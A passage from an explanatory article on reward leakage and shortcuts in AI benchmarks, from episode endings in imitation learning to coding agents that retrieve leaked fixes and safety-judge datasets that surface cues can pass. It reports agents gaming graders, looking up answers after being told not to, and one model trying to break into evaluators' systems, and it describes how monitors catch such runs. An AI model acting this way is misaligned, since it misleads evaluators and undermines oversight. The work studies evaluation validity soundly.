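Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results show that the new versions aren't simply harder, but a drop in an agent's score isn't enough to show that it relied on a shortcut. An agent that has never seen a stationary car might fail because the scene is unfamiliar, even if it never depended on a particular cue.

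Pong provides stronger evidence. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agents used the opponent's paddle to decide where to move, and played worse when experimenters hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. Heat maps had not revealed this because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that understood the game.

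*HackAtari* has a version of the game in which the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The opponent's paddle then no longer reveals where the ball is, and the agent can still see everything a human player would use. Painting over the opponent would also remove the cue, but it would remove part of the game too.

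## How can the end of an episode give the reward away?

Even when a black rectangle covers the score, the agent can still tell when an episode ends. In environments with *variable* episode length, an episode ends when a condition is met, such as a robot falling over or a car reaching a flag. With *fixed* length, every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does. Designers usually base the ending conditions for variable-length episodes on success or failure, so the timing of the end carries information about R*.

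### One bit is enough

In CartPole, a beginner's exercise in reinforcement learning, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart leaves its range, or 500 steps have passed, according to *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has 200 steps to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, according to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*.

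Suppose a reward-learning method has learned nothing and assigns the same reward c to every step. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. An episode of T steps is then worth

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ).

The table gives this sum for γ = 0.99.

| Task and outcome | Steps | Return if c = +1 | Return if c = −1 |
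|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole falls early | 20 | 18.2 | −18.2 |
| CartPole, pole stays up | 500 | 99.3 | −99.3 |
| MountainCar, car reaches the flag | 110 | 66.9 | −66.9 |
| MountainCar, car never arrives | 200 | 86.6 | −86.6 |

An agent that receives a constant reward c at every step learns to survive if c is +1, which is right for CartPole, and to finish quickly if c is −1, which is right for MountainCar. The size of c doesn't change how policies rank, so the learner needs only the sign, which a random guess would get right half the time. This works because the true rewards are also constant, at +1 per step in CartPole and −1 in MountainCar. The agent still has to learn to balance the pole or climb the hill through ordinary reinforcement learning. If every episode had the same length, a constant reward would give every policy the same return, and the agent would learn nothing from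 it.

An ending can damage a safety test more than the lamp did in the vase example. The lamp had no effect on a robot trained on R alone, because R didn't depend on it. But suppose the testers save computing time by ending the episode when the vase breaks, two steps along the short route. A robot that takes that route now loses 2 points and never gets the 10 for reaching the goal, while the long route still earns it 2. The robot therefore learns to go round the vase from R alone, without any labels, and gets a perfect score on R*. The ending condition has in effect added the vase to R, but the testers might wrongly conclude that their method avoids side effects nobody mentioned.

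### How an imitation method acquires a sign

The problem is best known from *adversarial imitation learning*, in which an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour without receiving a reward from the environment. The standard method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. For each state and action, the discriminator outputs D, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The agent earns more reward for steps with a higher D.

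One common formula for turning the discriminator's output D into a reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. When the discriminator can't tell the learner from the expert and outputs 0.5, the first gives +0.69 and the second −0.69. Standard implementations treat the reward after an episode ends as zero, so ending an episode forfeits future reward under the first formula and avoids future losses under the second, whatever the expert did.

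Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show this with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent steps back once from the second state to the first, so it takes four steps instead of two. An ideal discriminator gives the backward step a D of 0, and hence no reward, because the expert never takes it. The opening move makes up half of each agent's steps, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.693. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.099. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

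- Expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78
- Detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent that delays finishing can earn more reward than the expert it is supposed to copy. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. Even then, an agent can earn at least as much by looping forever as by finishing if the discount factor γ is about 0.618 or more, and in practice γ is close to 1.

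Researchers often deal with this by choosing the formula to suit the task, with log D for mazes and −log(1 − D) for survival games. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that this choice requires some knowledge of the true reward. The researcher has then supplied the one bit by hand, so the method's score partly reflects the researcher's knowledge.

The sign can also vary between implementations of the same algorithm. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tasks to show this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the right policy is to keep the episode going in EarlyTerm+ and end it in EarlyTerm−. They ran three public implementations of GAIL 15 times each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random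 on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A researcher who used only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which code was better.

Freire and colleagues also tested an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method for learning from preferences. Its performance varied between runs, from random to expert level. The method compared clips of equal length, which always have the same total reward in these tasks, so the comparisons gave it no information about the reward. Each run kept its randomly initialized reward function, and some of these happened to have the right sign.

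### Scores without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could do with only the reward's sign to learn from in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed the output D of an untrained discriminator at 0.5 and used −log(1 − D) as the reward, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from demonstrations. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score.

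People often cite this result as GAIL reaching a third of expert performance without demonstrations, which is accurate if they also mention that the part of GAIL that learns from an expert was switched off. The score is easy to explain. Hopper gives about 1 point per step the robot stays upright, plus more for moving forward, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still would score about 1,000.

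The agent also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations to make imitation harder, so this result is weaker evidence against cloning than it seems. They write that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it is given full demonstrations.

In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) took a version of GAIL that learns from images without seeing the expert's actions, and removed the part of the discriminator's loss that uses expert data. The discriminator then gave the same negative reward to every image. On two- and three-dimensional mazes where episodes ended early only on success, the altered method learned quickly, while the intact one failed. Dsouza suggests that trying to match the expert interfered with the leaked signal. On a benchmark of such mazes,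 a method that ignores its demonstrations would have scored higher than one that uses them.

The crippled method failed when the agent also had to avoid lava, which ends the episode just as the goal does. A negative reward makes the agent seek any quick ending, including the lava, and a positive reward makes it avoid the goal as well as the lava.

Dsouza also tried several rewards that were constant from the start, which should have worked in theory but didn't. Dsouza suggests that poor tuning or the difficulty of learning from images may be why. Another possibility is that the crippled discriminator's output wasn't constant early in training. It learned only to lower D on images the agent had already seen, so unfamiliar places may briefly have given higher rewards, which would have encouraged exploration. The ending probably supplied the goal, but it may not account for all of the learning.

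Jena and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five small grids, with constant rewards as well as trained ones. The table gives success rates over three training runs, with 20 test episodes for each.

| Task | What ends the episode early | Constant −0.69 | Trained, log D | Trained, absorbing state | Trained, log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
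| DoorKey | Goal, behind a locked door | 25% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Any of four doors; only red counts | 38% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | Blue door, even if red is still shut | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| DistShift | Goal or lava | 65% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

An agent trained with a constant reward gets a perfect score in the empty room, so a perfect score there is no evidence that a method learned from the expert. In GoToDoor, the agent heads for the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. The paper's text gives 25% for this, but its table gives 38%. In RedBlueDoors, the agent can end the episode by opening the blue door without first opening the red one, and it never succeeds.

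The 65% in DistShift is surprising given Dsouza's result with lava. How well an agent does with a constant reward probably depends on which ending it reaches first, so adding a bad ending to a maze doesn't necessarily remove the leak.

### The "done" signal and other metadata

The same leak affects research on *curiosity*, in which agents are rewarded for reaching situations they can't predict and get no reward from the game. This research is meant to measure exploration, so it matters whether anything else could be teaching the agent to play well. Many environments send a signal called "done" when an episode ends. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that this signal often leaks the true reward. In Breakout, for example, an agent can get a high score if it receives only +1 for every step it is alive and 0 on death, because it has to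 hit the ball to stay alive.

Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal in their study of 54 environments. Their agents treated death as one more transition, with the next game's rewards still counting towards the return. The agents mostly avoided dying anyway, because death took them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. This is better evidence for curiosity than the same behaviour with the signal left in. Burda and colleagues add that researchers had neglected the problem in earlier experiments without game rewards.

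At each step, a typical environment also returns a dictionary called "info", which is separate from the picture and the reward and is meant for debugging and logging. Gymnasium allows it to contain measures of the agent's performance, variables hidden from the observation, and the separate terms that make up the reward. Dsouza gives the example of robotics environments that record a flag called "is_success" when the agent achieves its goal, and this flag may well be R* itself.

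Whether such data leaks depends on which program reads it. The network that chooses actions usually receives only the observation, but the code that trains it receives everything. Dsouza points to Stable Baselines3, a popular library that checks whether an episode ended because time ran out. If it did, the library adds an estimate of the future reward the agent would have earned, and otherwise it adds nothing. This is correct in ordinary reinforcement learning, where running out of time is not a failure. In a test of reward learning, it lets information about why an episode ended reach the agent's training.

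Newer software makes that reason more explicit. The old "done" signal did not distinguish a completed task from an expired time limit. Gymnasium's *Gym Migration Guide* explains that the current interface reports "terminated" when the agent has completed or failed the task and "truncated" when something external, such as a time limit, stopped it. This fixes a source of training errors, but it also gives a reward-learning method with access to both signals exact information about which endings the designers considered meaningful.

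### What each repair leaves open

The simplest fix is to change the reward formula, though this doesn't remove the information in the ending. Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and is zero when D is 0.5. It did best, or tied for best, on all five of their grids. But Kostrikov and colleagues note that a discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so this reward starts out mostly negative and agents often learn to end episodes early.

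Kostrikov and colleagues' own repair is to learn a reward for what happens after the end. They add an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode finishes and never leaves, and mark it with an extra input to the discriminator. If the expert tends to reach this state, its reward can rise, and if the expert avoids it, its reward can fall. The final step of an episode is then worth

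r_final + γ r_absorbing / (1 − γ),

where r_final is the reward for the step itself. With γ = 0.99, the absorbing reward counts 99 times as much as the final step's own reward.

That large weight is a problem when an episode can end in several ways. The absorbing state looks the same however the agent got there, so a strong reward for reaching it can mask the difference between a good ending and a bad one. Jena and colleagues attribute the 26% in GoToDoor to this. They tested their own adaptation of the method, which may account for some of the shortfall.

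A more basic limitation is that absorbing states remove the bias but still let the ending reveal information about the reward. According to the documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning methods, the correction only allows different algorithms to exploit the ending equally. That makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but it doesn't show that any of them could succeed without that information.

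Fixed episode length deals with the leak more directly. The seals suite offers several ways to impose it, some better than others. For simulated robots, it can turn off the ending condition, so that a Hopper that falls over lies on the ground for the rest of the episode. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested the methods in their *imitation* library on robots modified this way. GAIL scored 2,671 on Hopper, against 2,631 for the expert, so it can learn this task from demonstrations without help from the ending. AIRL, a related method that also tries to recover the expert's reward function, scored 722 on the Walker robot, against 2,673 for the expert. Gleave and colleagues say that the original tests of AIRL didn't include Walker, so it may just do badly there.

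Other tasks have no natural way to continue, so a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, has to supply one. seals' *Utilities* describes two such wrappers. The first keeps returning one fixed observation after the real episode is over, ignores the agent's actions, and leaves the info dictionary empty. The second starts a new episode without signaling the change, but stores the last observation of the old one in the info dictionary under the name "terminal_observation", so any code that reads the dictionary can still detect when an episode ended.

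With the first wrapper, the sign of a constant reward no longer matters, but the ending condition still marks the goal very clearly. If an expert reaches the flag in MountainCar after 110 steps and the wrapper repeats the last observation up to step 200, 45% of the demonstration shows the car at the flag. Dsouza also points out that nobody knows what the right action is once the agent has reached the goal. If the expert's recorded actions there differ from the agent's, the discriminator may learn from a meaningless difference.

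Training usually takes longer with fixed-length episodes, because the agent keeps practising in situations where its actions no longer matter. Fixing the length also doesn't remove other metadata. Fetch Reach, in which a robot arm moves to a target, never ends early and by default lasts 50 steps, according to Gymnasium-Robotics. But it belongs to the family of environments in which Dsouza found the success flag.

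The imitation library requires fixed-length episodes by default. If a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or its preference-learning method in an environment with variable-length episodes, the program stops with an error. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning or to DAgger, a method in which the expert also labels the states the learner visits, because both learn from individual steps and can't exploit episode length. The check is useful mainly because it alerts users who have never heard of the problem. Users can turn it off with one setting, and it won't detect a success flag or a score on the screen.

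### Real tasks end too

One could object that fixed-length episodes make tests less realistic, since a delivery ends when the parcel arrives and a crashed car stops driving. By the definition of a leak, though, an ending is not a leak if deployment supplies the same ending with the same meaning. If a company will train its robot in a hall where every fall ends the run, and it wants the robot to stay upright, the robot may fairly learn from those endings. The imitation developers reply that people design benchmark endings by hand for each task, and that real tasks don't usually have such informative ones. For example, a cleaning robot's shift ends at five o'clock whether or not the room is clean, and it doesn't end when the robot breaks a vase.

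The developers do allow variable-length episodes when the ending condition is trivial and the target behaviour is complex. Their example is a robot solving a Rubik's cube, where the episode ends if the robot falls over. The ending still helps the learner, but it gives almost no information about how to solve the cube. The developers ask researchers to disclose variable lengths prominently, which seems a reasonable standard for safety tests too.

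Some training methods deliberately put safety information into episode endings. In *Stochastic Decision Horizon Control* (2026), the episode has some probability of continuing after each action, and breaking a safety constraint lowers that probability. When rewards are positive, a violation therefore reduces the agent's expected future reward. This is a legitimate way to train an agent on constraints that its designers can write down, but it would spoil a test of whether the agent can discover unwritten ones, for the same reason that ending the episode at the broken vase did.

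If finishing is part of the task, a tester can let the agent decide when to end the episode. MineRL describes one such competition, BASALT, set in the video game Minecraft. In one task, the agent must find a cave and then press the escape key to end the episode. The environment has no reward function, and human judges decide how well the agent did. An agent that stops in an open field gets no signal that it was wrong, though the judges can mark it down.

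## How do language-model agents find answers in their test environments?

A language-model agent with a shell, the text interface for running commands on a computer, largely chooses its own observations. It can open any file it has permission to read and, with a network connection, fetch much of the public web. A tester can inspect the small picture of the game that an Atari agent receives to see what it gives away, but nobody can check all those files and web pages in advance. What leaks also depends on the agent, because an agent learns nothing from a stray file it never opens, so a testbed that worked for last year's models may leak to this year's.

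### Where the answers are

Many coding benchmarks are especially likely to leak answers because people have already solved their tasks. SWE-bench uses real bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) calls it the standard testbed for software-engineering agents. The agent gets the full code repository, and hidden tests check its repair. The original developers' fix is in later versions of the code on the web, and it may also survive in the version history stored with the agent's copy.

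Answers also turn up in less obvious places. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, ran a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string. CAISI later realised that someone had accidentally left one of the strings in a configuration file, where agents had found it. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a plain-English error message originally contained the literal fix.

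Sometimes the task description itself contains the answer, so the agent doesn't need to search for it. A bug report may link to the fix or include a developer's comment that explains it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 check of one agent and model on SWE-bench, in which 32.67% of the apparent successes involved a leaked solution. That figure doesn't apply to other agents.

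An agent can also pick up on cues that reveal much less than a full solution. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy installed on its machine. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

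### The first counts were low

In late 2025, CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. In introducing the results, Hamin and Edelman distinguish *solution contamination*, which is close to reward leakage, from *grader gaming*, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring. For example, an agent games the grader if it crashes a server by flooding it with data when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability.

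CAISI searched the logs by giving several language models each transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). People then checked the successful cases. Solution contamination accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on the hacking puzzles and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of SWE-bench. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

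NIST's *Background* to these results also cites a finding by the company Scale AI that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15%. That drop applies only to questions for which the agents had retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three web-search agents and found that this happened for about 3% of questions. Even if the drop was 15 percentage points, the overall score would fall by only about half a point.

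The experiment is still valuable because Han and colleagues compared the same questions with and without the site. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports larger numbers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, one agent in that study retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got at least 97% of those right. When it found only traces of the benchmark, it got 84% right. But this comparison is weaker because the questions were different, and the most widely reposted ones may also be easier.

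### Using an answer and needing it

Newer coding agents look for answers far more often. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. They first removed future versions of the code from the local history, then ran each task three times per condition.

The same three language models that had served as agents then read each *trajectory*, the full record of an agent's reasoning, commands and results. They decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and whether the shortcut had helped. Shortcuts included fetching the original project's code, searching the local history for later changes, and writing out a solution remembered from training, which is training-set contamination rather than a leak.

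In the table, the final column counts runs in which a shortcut helped and the solution passed the tests.

| Model | Condition | Solved | Attempted a shortcut | Solved with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network on | 80.6% | 60.7% | 35.7% |
| | Network off | 71.2% | 58.7% | 15.2% |
| | Network on, told to work independently | 73.4% | 14.2% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network on | 87.7% | 84.7% | 63.9% |
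| | Network off | 75.1% | 83.3% | 18.6% |
| | Network on, told to work independently | 75.3% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network on | 89.6% | 90.1% | 72.1% |
| | Network off | 76.9% | 91.0% | 26.3% |
| | Network on, told to work independently | 76.9% | 13.8% | 5.7% |

Turning off the network barely changed how often the agents tried to find answers, but it prevented them from fetching the original code. Searching the cleaned history never worked either, so almost all the remaining successes came from memory.

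With the network on, Qwen solved 72.1% of its runs with the help of a shortcut, but its score fell by only 12.7 points when the network was off. It could evidently solve many of these tasks without looking up the answer, although memory still helped with some. Jain reports a similar pattern at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and tests its own model alongside others. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. When it lost access, its score fell by 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop would have been about 55 points if the model had needed the fix every time it retrieved it.

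The points that agents lost offline probably came from leaked answers rather than from useful tools. GLM and Qwen scored almost exactly the same when they were told to work independently with the network on as when the network was off. This helps to rule out an effect like the one in Atari, where hiding the score hurt even agents that received the true reward.

The instruction forbids agents to look at the original project, search for later changes or reproduce code from memory, and warns that a solution found that way will be discarded. Ludwig and colleagues write that it virtually eliminates successes that depend on shortcuts, but their own human check gives some reason to doubt this. Two of them reviewed Qwen's runs on 100 tasks. When Qwen had the instruction and network access, they found a successful shortcut in 33 runs, while the judges found one in 10 runs. The sample favoured tasks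 whose results varied between conditions, so 33% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Without the instruction, the human reviewers found successful shortcuts in 88 runs, so the instruction's effect is large by either count.

Agents also search for answers when few are available. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, the models attempted shortcuts in 55% to 89% of runs with network access, but a shortcut helped them solve the task in only 3% to 8%. On tasks based on existing games, *GameLogicBench* (2026) found that four of five agent configurations retrieved the original source code when given network access, and all four scored higher than they did without it.

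### When is a pass unearned?

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass *unearned* if the agent gets full credit without demonstrating the ability the task was meant to test. They call the share of passes that are unearned the *integrity gap*.

An agent can receive an unearned pass without misconduct. In one case, an agent wrote all seven tests that a task required, and they worked, but it put them in a new file instead of the existing one the task specified. The grader mistakenly gave full credit. Luo and colleagues call a pass a *violation* only if the record contains evidence of a specific way of bypassing the task, a deliberate choice to use it (unless the act is inherently deceptive), and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

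An agent's deliberate choice to look up an answer is hard to judge because looking things up is a normal part of programming. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a data-import feature to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The agent found the feature in the project's public code and copied the files, which broke no explicit rule. An engineer who did this at work might deserve praise for saving time, but in the test, a pass earned this way gives almost no evidence of whether the agent could have written the feature. Jain argues against banning network access from every evaluation, since some are meant to measure how well an agent uses the resources around it.

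In *UserSWE* (2026), reviewers judge separately whether the agent tried to cheat in each run and whether its score can be trusted. They can flag an attempt even if it was blocked, but they mark the score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final result.

Luo and colleagues presume that a pass is legitimate unless there is evidence against it. One language model judges each trajectory, a second challenges the verdict, and another settles any disagreement. To check this process, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 trajectories. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 cases, but one was consistently harsher, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. When most passes look fine, two people can agree often without sharing a standard for the difficult ones.

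The main results cover 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. Violations were most common on SWE-bench Pro, where they mostly involved reading the fix in the version history:

| Developer | Model | Tasks passed with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
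| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Luo and colleagues took these runs from existing evaluations that differed in the access they gave agents to history and the network, so the newest models may have had fewer answers available to them. For this reason, the researchers decline to attribute the fall to better alignment. A high score doesn't require violations, since GPT-6 Astra passed 96 of 104 tasks without any.

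### What a monitor can catch

People can't read thousands of long trajectories, so evaluators increasingly depend on automated monitors, which also need testing. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a dataset for testing these monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. In 103 of the transcripts, a model tried to get around a task's constraints without being prompted to do so. These cases include more than leaks. For example, one model that had to make a training script faster skipped the training and submitted the original model as the result.

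METR's MALT dataset also includes 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless, about 8,200 that METR presumes harmless, and many in which METR told models to underperform deliberately. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. If 10 runs in 1,000 involved cheating, such a monitor would catch 8 or 9 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so it can reduce how much people have to read but can't replace human reviewers. The 1% rate is only an illustration, because METR warns that the frequencies in MALT don't show how common these behaviours are.

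MALT and the studies above record what models did in ordinary tests, whereas an adversarial audit attacks a benchmark to find out which exploits are possible.

### Two inferences from one shortcut

Developers and governments use capability scores to decide whether a model is dangerous, so a leak can distort those decisions. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

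| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is a reasonable way to avoid rewarding cheating, but it can make a model look less capable, and hence less dangerous, than it is. The coding results suggest that models often take shortcuts on tasks they could have solved anyway. Counting these attempts as successes can make a model look more capable and more dangerous than it is. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but leaks could have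 affected the other scores too.

The second inference is about the agent's conduct. NIST argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for a score's validity, regardless of whether the model understood that a solution was unwanted. That understanding matters a great deal when judging conduct, and a failed attempt at an unwanted solution can be as informative as a successful one.

| What the agent did | Can it inflate the capability score? | Evidence of bad conduct |
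|---|---|---|
| Read a fix contained in the bug report | Yes | None |
| Copied a public fix that no rule put off limits | Yes | Weak |
| Looked up a fix after being told not to | Yes | Stronger |
| Tried to break into the testers' systems and failed | No | Strong |

The last row is an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A configuration mistake had made a hacking test impossible, and the model taking it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert.

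Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests, and more capable models did not consistently try more often. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules, but in a few cases the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

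How agents behave in a test also depends on their instructions. Jain saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told agents to keep working without stopping, and the models in *Shortcutting the Fix* made far fewer when told to work independently. Most of the shortcuts those models originally took broke no rule they had been given, so they are only weak evidence that the models are willing to disobey. The models still tried to find the answer in 10% to 14% of runs after being explicitly told not to, which is more worrying.

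METR found some reassurance in the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had noticed and reported other misbehaviour by the model, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models show much less of this behaviour, because they may have learned to hide it.

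## Can a safety benchmark be passed on surface cues alone?

In many safety benchmarks, the model reads a fixed text, such as the record of an agent's actions, and picks a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The correct label serves as R*. Because the model has nothing to search, a leak has to come from the text itself or from the make-up of the dataset. Researchers can measure such leaks by running the benchmark on rules too crude to have the ability being tested. If a crude rule scores well, a model's high score is weak evidence of that ability.

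### A judge that always answers "unsafe"

The crudest rule doesn't read the text at all. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks models to judge 571 records of agents at work, and its headline metric is F1. This combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the judge catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose that a share p of the records is unsafe and a judge always answers "unsafe". It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. A share p of its verdicts is correct, so its precision is p. This gives

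F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

In R-Judge, 301 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a judge that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on R-Judge. Five scored lower than this constant judge, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. A judge that flips a coin would score only 0.51, because the F1 of a judge with no information rises with the share of records it calls unsafe.

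F1 behaves this way because it gives no direct credit for clearing a safe record. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages the share of unsafe records the judge catches and the share of safe records it clears. The constant judge scores 1 on the unsafe records and 0 on the safe ones, for an average of 0.5, which is no better than the coin.

The choice of metric matters for real models too. In the table below, the figures marked "about" are derived from the other figures, which Wang and colleagues report.

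| Judge | Unsafe records caught | Safe records cleared | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 100% | 4% | About 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | About 55% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The three have almost equal F1 scores. But as a guard, Llama-3.1-8B would block nearly everything an agent did, while o3-mini would let harmless work through and miss almost half of the unsafe cases.

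The constant judge does even better on AgentHarm-Traj, a dataset of single agent steps that Demirkiran and Ernstberger also audited. Of its 731 steps, 525 are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 score of 0.836. TS-Guard, a published guard model, scores 0.902, only 0.066 higher.

These scores count every step equally, but the steps come from 197 interactions of very different lengths. The harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and the benign ones 1.65. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore recalculated the guard's scores with equal weight for each interaction. The matching baseline comes from the formula above.

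| Weighting | Share unsafe | F1, always "unsafe" | F1, TS-Guard | Balanced accuracy, TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By step | 72% | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.754 |
| By interaction | 37% | 0.535 | 0.719 | 0.776 |

TS-Guard's F1 falls by 0.18, but the baseline's falls further, so the guard's lead grows from 0.07 to 0.18. The guard's balanced accuracy also rises slightly. The drop in F1 therefore doesn't show that the guard is worse than it seemed. An F1 score means little unless readers know the share of unsafe items and the unit of counting.

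### A tag and a table of tool names

In the AgentDojo-Traj dataset, a tag wraps text injected from outside sources. A rule that answers "unsafe" whenever the tag appears catches all 352 unsafe steps and wrongly flags 321 of the 868 safe ones. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 352/673, or 0.523, so its F1 is 0.687. The constant judge, which always answers "unsafe", would score only 0.448 here because less than a third of the steps are unsafe.

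Demirkiran and Ernstberger then also required the current tool's name to begin with one of 11 verbs, such as "send", "delete" or "update". This raised F1 to 0.802. The combined rule still catches 97% of the unsafe steps and has a balanced accuracy of 0.894. It does not check what the user asked for or whether the action serves that request.

Tool names alone were even more informative. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that records, for each tool, whether most of the steps that used it were unsafe. The table scored 0.901 on new interactions from the same four domains. It could score this high because 40 of the 51 tool names occur with only one label.

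The table's F1 fell to 0.495 when it was built from three domains and tested on the fourth. Most of the steps in a new domain used tools that were not in the table, so it labelled them "safe" by default and missed 209 unsafe steps. But missing entries don't fully explain the fall. On the 211 steps with familiar tools, the table scored 0.797, slightly below the constant judge. Since 143 of those steps were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would have scored 0.808.

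A guard that had learned these associations would do very well on the benchmark but would not help a company with different tools. Finding out whether any guard has learned them requires experiments on the guard itself.

### True answers that look true

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Each question in the original multiple-choice version has one correct answer and several wrong ones. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) found two tricks for picking the correct answer without seeing the question. The first is to rule out answers that say the same thing in different words, since only one answer can be correct. The second is to pick an answer that stands apart from the rest, which is usually right. They calculated that combining the tricks could score about 80%, compared with 22% for random guessing. When they had a language model apply the tricks, it scored 67%.

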